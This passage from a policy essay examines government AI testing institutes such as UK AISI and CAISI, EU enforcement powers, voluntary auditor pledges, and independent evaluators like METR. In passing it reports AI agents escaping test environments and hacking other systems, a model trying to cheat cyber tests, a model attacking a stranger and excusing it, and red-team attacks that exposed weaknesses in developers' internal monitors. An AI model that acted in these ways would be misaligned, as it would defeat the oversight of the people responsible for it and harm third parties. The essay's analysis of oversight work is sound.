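Outsiders can't yet tell how well the procedure works because the framework is still secret. The government withheld key documents from Protect Democracy despite an agreement they had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

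### Auditors, fines and pending bills

The White House added a second voluntary arrangement in September 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with four commitments and no dates. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, didn't sign. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and in November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor them, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

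The dates followed in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed with the president's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

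A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five deadlines covers publishing an auditor's findings or giving a model to a government. The accord could still produce useful safety work, since an auditor inside a company may see training records that UK AISI has never had. But each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and a developer that dislikes the findings can look for another auditor next year.

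European law depends less on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that sells in Europe for refusing it access to a model for an evaluation, whereas the developer could simply decline a request from UK AISI.

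| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Must the developer take part? | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other federal agencies | No | None in the order |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No | None announced |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, if it sells in the EU | Fines or restrictions on sale |
| US export controls | Nobody has to | Yes | Penalties under export law |

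The Commission hasn't yet shown what it can do with these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. An investigation also aims to find out whether a company broke the law, not to do research, and the company has reason to hand over only what it must. By contrast, OpenAI wanted UK AISI's help, and gave it the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and the wording of OpenAI's safeguard policies.

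The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into US law, and Transformer expected this to protect CAISI somewhat from political pressure. Stronger proposals would require approval before an advanced model is released or put government evaluators inside companies, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

Officials have good reasons to keep some test results secret. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps anyone who wants to use it. A published test loses its value if developers train their models on the questions, deliberately or not, and a classified benchmark avoids this. A foreign intelligence service could also use detailed results to decide which model is most worth stealing. Budd, who wanted more publication, took the risk of theft seriously. But secrecy also creates a security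 risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems would become a target if they held sensitive details about models.

One argument for publication is that testers make mistakes. UK AISI, for example, published an error it found in a task description from its July cyber tests, so that other evaluators could avoid it and readers could take it into account. If the NSA made a similar error in its classified benchmark, it could designate the wrong model or miss one it should have designated, and no outside researcher could notice. Publication also lets researchers repeat a test with other models and gives customers a source of information besides the seller.

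These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a result can usually be published without the method behind it. UK AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded on the hardest simulated network AISI tests with, but did not explain how an attacker could repeat this. In July, during the American pause, AISI also published its cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers publish similar scores in their system cards, and it is hard to see why it would be more dangerous for CAISI to publish a score than for OpenAI to do so.

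The Kimi K3 report makes the American policy harder to explain on security grounds alone. Days before the model could be downloaded, UK AISI and CAISI announced that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A criminal could use that information directly. Publishing it was still defensible, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are online and defenders needed the warning. But publication is less risky with closed American models, because testers can wait to report until the developer has repaired the safeguard.

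Security is a good reason to withhold test questions, methods and unrepaired weaknesses, sometimes for a long time. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the model's name, the dates of access, the subjects that testers covered and a short statement of the result. CAISI could probably publish that much about most of its evaluations without helping an attacker. Commercial confidentiality might be a bigger obstacle, but the confidentiality terms are still unknown.

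Unpredictable access causes a separate problem. In their letter, the senators warned that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice or explanation. They also noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, though a single price movement proves little. Allies that switched would be using models whose developers have no testing agreement with either government. At least one of those models, Kimi K3, also has weaker safeguards.

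### What cyber tests can reveal about alignment

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as part of an apparent shift from AI safety (which includes giving models human values) to protecting systems from threats such as cyberattacks. But cyber access can still produce alignment research. UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, the most informative study from any of these partnerships, began with a routine cyber evaluation, and UK AISI also caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in cyber tests. Hacking tasks are long and difficult and often contain obstacles, so a model has many opportunities to do something nobody asked for.

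Whether testers learn anything from this depends on what they record. A benchmark score counts the targets a model broke into, so it might even go up if the model succeeded by attacking a bystander or tampering with the test. UK AISI could study why Mythos 5 misbehaved because it had alignment researchers, the model's written reasoning and permission to publish. Order 14409 doesn't guarantee any of these. The NSA may have skilled people who read the transcripts for signs of deception, but its assessments go to developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

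The cyber threshold also limits which models the government can expect to see. UK AISI tests whether models sabotage safety research. Those tests don't require a model with exceptional hacking skills, and they are closer to the situation inside an AI company, where a misaligned model could do a lot of harm. If access depended on a cyber benchmark, the government would get to run such tests only by chance.

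American security agencies have begun to deal with unintended AI behaviour under the name "control incidents". In October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, in breach of the limits its operator set. This definition would cover what Mythos 5 did in July and is close to the ordinary meaning of an alignment failure.

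The practices cover preparing for, detecting, stopping and recovering from incidents. This is safety work, and a laboratory that verified containment before restarting its agents, as the practices advise, would be less likely to repeat UK AISI's accident. But incident response is a different task from finding out why a model attacks a stranger after recognising that the stranger is real. The last of the ten practices, which NIST, NSA and CISA addressed to companies that train or evaluate agents, is to share information publicly. At the time, CAISI had not published a report on an American model for almost two years.

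## Who decides what is studied

Officials stopped CAISI's reports on American models but let its testing continue. The power to choose what is tested is separate from the power to stop reports. Developers might choose the tests because they own the models, ministers and security agencies because they control budgets and jobs, or the institutes' own researchers because few other people in government understand the subject. The evidence would look different in each case.

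| Who sets the agenda | Expected in the money | Expected in staffing | Expected in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Companies pay for core work | Senior staff come from developers and go back to them | Few findings that embarrass a partner |
| Ministers and security agencies | Budgets depend on following instructions | Politicians pick and remove directors | Subjects change soon after instructions do |
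| The institutes' researchers | Steady public funding with few conditions | Scientists choose their colleagues | Subjects follow gaps in knowledge, including ones that no minister or company raised |

Many facts fit more than one row. If an institute hired a biologist from OpenAI to study bioweapons, the company, the minister and the scientists might all be pleased, so the hire wouldn't show which of them chose the topic. The useful evidence comes from cases where they would want different things.

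### Two budgets and two ratios

Press accounts disagree about how much larger UK AISI's budget is than CAISI's. ABC News put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer put it at about $15 million, which makes UK AISI's almost six times as large. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology.

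The British figure is official. The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million per financial year. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound:

£66 million ≈ $88 million

$88 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 8.8

$88 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9

UK AISI has nearly nine times CAISI's regular funding and about six times CAISI's total funding for the year. The British government's 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would be £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four, so the institute can plan to stay roughly its present size.

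American official figures are less exact. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported that Congress gave NIST "up to $10 million" to set up the institute in 2024, a year when NIST's whole budget fell by nearly 12%. NIST could have spent less than the full $10 million. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) gives a combined total of $13.8 million for the Commerce Department's AI safety work and an Energy Department project on nuclear emergencies.

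Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, told FedScoop that CAISI's award from the fund was a one-time grant and that AI safety needed steady appropriations. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for another $10 million, but Congress refused. A House bill would now raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allow, while an earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million.

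OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't want weak testers. But a developer might well prefer a well-funded institute that tests by agreement to a regulator that can block a release.

A small budget forces researchers to choose what to study, though it doesn't determine what they choose. An institute that can't afford to carry out all six of its official duties properly will tend to drop work that nobody in government asked for, and alignment research isn't one of those duties.

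No developer is known to pay for either institute's core work. In Britain, company money comes mainly through the Alignment Project, a grant fund for outside researchers. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of UK AISI's annual budget, but the institute passes the money on to those researchers. UK AISI sets the fund's goals. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

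OpenAI joined seven months after the fund opened with a list of priorities, which suggests that it didn't choose these subjects. The companies may have more say over the largest grants. According to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, the "coalition of funders" could consider projects above the normal limit of £1 million. None of the first 60 grants exceeded that limit, so the funders apparently haven't used this option.

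UK AISI doesn't depend on donated computing, since it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Universities are in a weaker position. Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing for research on robotics safety and the security of foundation models, and a department with no other large computer has good reason to study those subjects.

### Where the staff come from

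Both institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, partly because few other employers train people to do this work. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, recounts leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. One of the institute's research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, had led alignment work at OpenAI.

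A recruit from an AI developer might go easy on former colleagues, or hope to work with them again. Recruits could also bring the developers' ideas about which risks matter. OpenAI and DeepMind had teams working on alignment before either government had an institute, and alignment now makes up about three in ten of the studies on UK AISI's blog. Someone who worries more about unfair decisions on jobs or benefits could reasonably see this as the government continuing the industry's agenda with public money.

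The choice of subject doesn't show whether anyone influenced the researchers, because those who came from developers would probably choose alignment anyway. The findings are better evidence. UK AISI has published universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and an account of Claude Mythos 5 making bad excuses for attacking a stranger. Neither seems like the work of people protecting a past or future employer.

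The safeguards against conflicts of interest are less clear. Federal law bars American officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and British civil servants need approval for some of the jobs they take after leaving. Neither institute appears to have made public how it applies such rules to, for example, a tester who still owns shares in OpenAI. There are also no known figures on how many staff later join developers, which would be needed to judge whether the institutes serve as a route into industry.

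UK AISI's leaders have links to the state at least as strong as their links to companies. Its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former technology investor and a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said his appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security.

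Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer. When she stepped back for personal reasons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was therefore helping to attract data-centre investment from developers while helping to lead the body that tests their models. There is no sign that this softened any test, but separating the jobs would have avoided the conflict.

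### Washington's control of CAISI

CAISI's directors have had much less job security. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Two months earlier, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms limiting Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center.

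Burns's removal fits political control of CAISI much better than control by developers, since Anthropic couldn't keep its own former researcher in the job. It doesn't show that the White House objected to any particular research, because Burns had hardly had time to propose any. But a successor would have learned how quickly the job could end. Chris Fall, who replaced him, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

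In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be about April, the month the White House removed Burns.

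Accounts of the new arrangement differ. The Information described a planned move with named supervisors, which would give the White House a regular part in assigning work. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press only that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which might involve no more than a weekly phone call.

A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This explanation has some merit, since CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence on the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. Staff who work closer to the people making such decisions are more likely to be heard. Supporters of the change also hope it will bring CAISI more money.

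Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy instead. The critics' fear involves control by both the state and developers, which can operate through the same office. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House job in March, helped persuade President Trump to delay the order on frontier models. Sacks dropped his opposition after the administration shortened the review period. Some developers had also given large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

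So a company that doesn't want CAISI to study a subject might not need to approach CAISI. But the dispute with Sacks was about how long the government could hold a model, and no similar intervention over what CAISI studies is publicly known.

Written instructions had begun to change long before this. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the US institute's research consortium a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The consortium was a large group of universities, companies and non-profits, and its agreements were separate from the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's new duties, set out in June, did not include the word "safety". NIST now describes the voluntary testing of developers' models as being for "priority national security capabilities".

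CAISI's published work has followed these instructions closely. Most of its recent reports on particular models are about Chinese ones, and much of its guidance is about security. Even its study of propaganda and censorship in Chinese models came from a White House plan. The clearest exception is its post on agents that cheat in tests, though that post also helps evaluators with their existing work.

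Political control is therefore the best explanation of what CAISI publishes, but it may not explain what CAISI studies as well. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that its testing and research had continued as they had under President Biden, and in July its head of AI safety was still an alignment researcher. If CAISI has done alignment research that it can't publish, outsiders would see the same short list of reports as if it had done none.

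### From safety to security in Britain

British ministers also replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better described the institute's work. The government promised that the institute would work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

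The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the UK AI Safety Institute's new name as part of a larger change. The group's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cites UK AISI's partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. It warns that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them risky to use for that purpose. On this view, "security" would mean helping the state to use AI, and research into whether AI is safe would suffer.

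Alignment research doesn't seem to have shrunk after UK AISI was renamed in February 2025. The research agenda it published on 6 May had three priorities, according to techUK (2025): "AI alignment and control", the most pressing security threats, and better methods of evaluation. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* described an increasing emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment and control.

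The institute's website now gives seven examples of its research areas:

- how much AI can help with cyberattacks
- how well safeguards prevent misuse
- alignment
- control
- autonomy, including whether AI can do its own AI research or copy itself
- influence on people's opinions
- how society can cope with the wide use of AI

Only the first two are security subjects in the ordinary sense, but the institute has also published work on most of the others.

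The wording of official answers suggests the same thing. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether UK AISI would get binding regulatory powers. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not promise any and described the institute's research on "the most serious emerging risks from AI" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That phrase and the examples after it closely match the research agenda AISI had published five months earlier.

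The minister's description therefore probably came from the institute, though the same civil servants may have written both. AISI also said in the agenda that it could not publish all its research objectives because the work is sensitive. Security agencies may have much more say over the unpublished objectives.

In 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister who had renamed UK AISI, openly pressed the Alan Turing Institute to change what it studied. The institute had worked on subjects such as health and the environment, and Kyle warned that it could lose £100 million in public funding unless it turned more towards defence, according to BusinessCloud. Its chief executive announced her departure that September, as it stepped up its defence work. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) describes the political pressure. Nobody is known to have threatened UK AISI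 in this way. But UK AISI is part of the government, so a minister who wanted a different agenda could have asked for one without threatening it.

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows that responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved with it. The department that promotes AI in government now also houses UK AISI, which looks for AI's dangers. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, worried about the delay, saying that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

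In July, the House of Commons business committee asked the institute for a meeting. The institute took almost two months to reply, and then proposed a date when the committee's members would be away. The committee's chair complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). The delay may just have been disorganisation during the move, but an institute that answers the Prime Minister faster than it answers Parliament is effectively overseen only by the Prime Minister.

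The clearest public example of the institute advising the Prime Minister is a November letter about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute's directors were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

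The institute's research agenda is better evidence than the letter that its researchers decide what is studied. It already covered autonomous systems in May 2025, 18 months before the letter and more than a year before Burnham took office. The letter was about losing control of AI rather than about hackers or terrorists, but it is weaker evidence because that subject suited other people too. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency, and he told the committee that people at leading developers, including Anthropic, had also said that intervention was needed.

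Researchers also seem to have considerable freedom to start new work. A job advertisement from the AI Security Institute describes a new team on the risks of AI agents, which the institute set up because models of those risks lag far behind the ones for cyberattacks and biology. The team is to focus on remedies that the British government is well placed to carry out, and to draw on the national security community. For most of the agenda, researchers probably find the gaps and the government's needs affect which ones they fill.

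### What developers control by granting access

A developer can affect research by choosing which models an institute gets, when, and under what confidentiality terms, even if it never asks anyone to drop a subject. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations, including UK AISI, had been able to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister meant this as praise for the institute, but it also shows that the institute's access depended on Anthropic, which could have chosen other testers.

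The choice of model affects what the public learns about each company. UK AISI's published findings on new closed models are nearly all about OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can therefore find out how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat, but not whether Google's latest Gemini model does the same. This gives developers an incentive to share less, since companies that share more get more unflattering publicity.

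The timing of access affects what testers can study. In a few days, they can run standard tasks and look for jailbreaks. After the July incident, UK AISI took almost three months to find out why a model had misbehaved. Late access therefore favours measuring what a model can do over researching why it behaves as it does, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

Confidentiality affects which explanations researchers can test. UK AISI states that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, yet its investigators did not get the details they needed about Mythos 5's training. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work. One of Burnham's four principles for AI is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly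 from inside the companies. This would weaken developers' control over access, but it is only a principle so far.

The UK government replies to such worries that cooperation gets results. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* points out that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving instead describes research that "translates unusually directly into policy" and a lot of access to senior decision makers. He was encouraging people to apply for jobs at the institute, so he had reason to stress the benefits. Neither reply addresses the studies that a developer could prevent by withholding a model.

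AISI can avoid the problem by choosing subjects it can study without anyone's permission, as it did in more than half of the 34 studies on its blog. On 26 October 2026 it published two more studies, both of biological AI tools. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Developers have the most control over research on closed models, particularly research on how those models behave inside the companies that built them.

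UK AISI has not visibly lost access by publishing unwelcome findings. It published a critical study of Mythos 5 on 23 October and reported on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in December. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, but that was before the study and followed a White House request. OpenAI likewise gave the institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards after the institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing.

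These cases are evidence that developers do not decide what the institute may find, but weaker evidence that they do not decide what it may study, because a refused request for access leaves no publication. Neither institute is known to publish how many access requests each developer refused, delayed or granted only in part.

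## What outside reviewers say, and what would have been done anyway

Few outside reviewers have tried to measure how much research the partnerships produce. Most have assessed related subjects, such as the law around UK AISI or developers' safety practices.

### Parliament and the auditors

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has carried out the most formal British review. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes its evidence session on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with UK AISI. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials.

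Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI. One is that the state has no statutory power to access models, and another is that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Other gaps concern safety evidence before release, incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system.

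The committee's complaint is that UK AISI lacks legal powers. An institute without them can still do excellent research on the models it gets, but UK AISI can't promise Parliament that it will get access to the next model.

An auditor could ask what the public gets for UK AISI's £66 million a year. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, has audited the 2025–26 accounts of DSIT, the institute's former parent department, but its *Science and innovation* page doesn't appear to list a study of UK AISI itself. Journalists have asked the question more loosely. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but thought it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

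### Scorecards and pledges

The newest scorecard of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the weakest area, existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophes such as losing control of AI.

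The three companies at the top have all let UK AISI test their models, but the partnerships may not explain their grades, because cautious companies are probably also the most willing to let testers in. The index also counts outside testing as good practice, and OpenAI led on risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". A company might therefore raise its grade by inviting more testers, even if they found serious problems. xAI received its failing grade two months after it signed with CAISI, which is too soon to judge that agreement.

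The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. None of the published memoranda calls for a developer to keep such a promise. Still, years of contact with government testers evidently didn't prevent the retreat.

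*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and only information the companies had made public. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

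A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so publicly. The difference matters most for weight security, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. Some of the promises were also hard to break. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company behind the leaders could have signed without having to do anything. The September version instead compared a company's new models with its own best one.

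At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. METR's *Updates* records a February 2025 list naming eight developers with such a policy, including G42 and xAI. It is much easier to check that a policy exists than that a company follows it. One reviewer commented in the July index that the weakened pause promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

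### What METR obtains without a government behind it

None of these reviews shows what would have happened without the partnerships. Comparing the state institutes with private evaluators comes closer, and the most useful comparison is with METR, a non-profit in California that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR lists UK AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so it isn't completely separate from governments, but it negotiates its own access to developers.

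METR published three reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither.

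The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do worse. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

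METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Halfway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Knowing that split would have helped show how much safety research the company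 does on its own, and no government is known to have the figure either.

The third review was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that it had plausibly exceeded this factor, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

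On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether METR influenced the decision.

In May, METR had also agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

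The table compares METR's terms with what is public about the state institutes.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Control over publication | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk probably low; the company's case inadequate |
| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast |
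| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Unreleased model, full reasoning, safeguard policies | Terms not public | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| UK AISI on Mythos 5, October 2026 | Full reasoning, cyber filters off, no training details | Terms not public | Model often continued attacks it had described as harmful |
| CAISI on American models, 2026 | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Terms not public | No report of its own on a named model |

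METR had deeper access to a company's internal workings than either state institute is known to have had. UK AISI's advantage was its access to models, which let it run experiments for months. METR's publication terms are also better known than the institutes', even though the institutes are public bodies.

METR kept up in volume with UK AISI, a much larger organisation. METR's list of updates from November 2025 to October 2026 includes seven reviews or tests that apparently needed a developer's cooperation. UK AISI published five that clearly did, and up to 15 if all the unclear ones count. Some of METR's seven are reviews of a company's own report and involved less work than a new experiment.

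The overlap in subjects matters more. Evaluators outside government had also tested developers' internal monitors, the subject of the UK AISI study that seemed the clearest case of research that depended on a partnership. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors, with results published in March 2026. Another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation for this kind of access, but they don't have to be governments.

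SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to developers' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. UK AISI doesn't share an office with developers, but they can also withdraw its access.

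### What developers publish alone

Developers also publish safety research that no outsider asked for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, argues in eight claims that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to lead to disaster. It lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Outsiders can challenge the argument in a report like this, but the company chooses what evidence to include.

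Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a better example of research that only a developer could do. The company had found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, and it then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Neither METR nor UK AISI has records on that scale. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

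However, the fourth incident came to light partly because an outsider was involved. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found the overlooked records in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. An evaluator can thus improve a company's research before reviewing it, because the company has to organize its records.

Much of the capability testing and some of the alignment research would probably have gone ahead without governments, judging by the work of METR and the developers themselves. For example, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's general release. UK AISI added alignment, monitoring and safeguard tests of the same model. Without UK AISI, OpenAI might have hired a firm to attack its safeguards, but a firm that wants repeat business is less free to report that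 it broke them in every round.

### What a state can add

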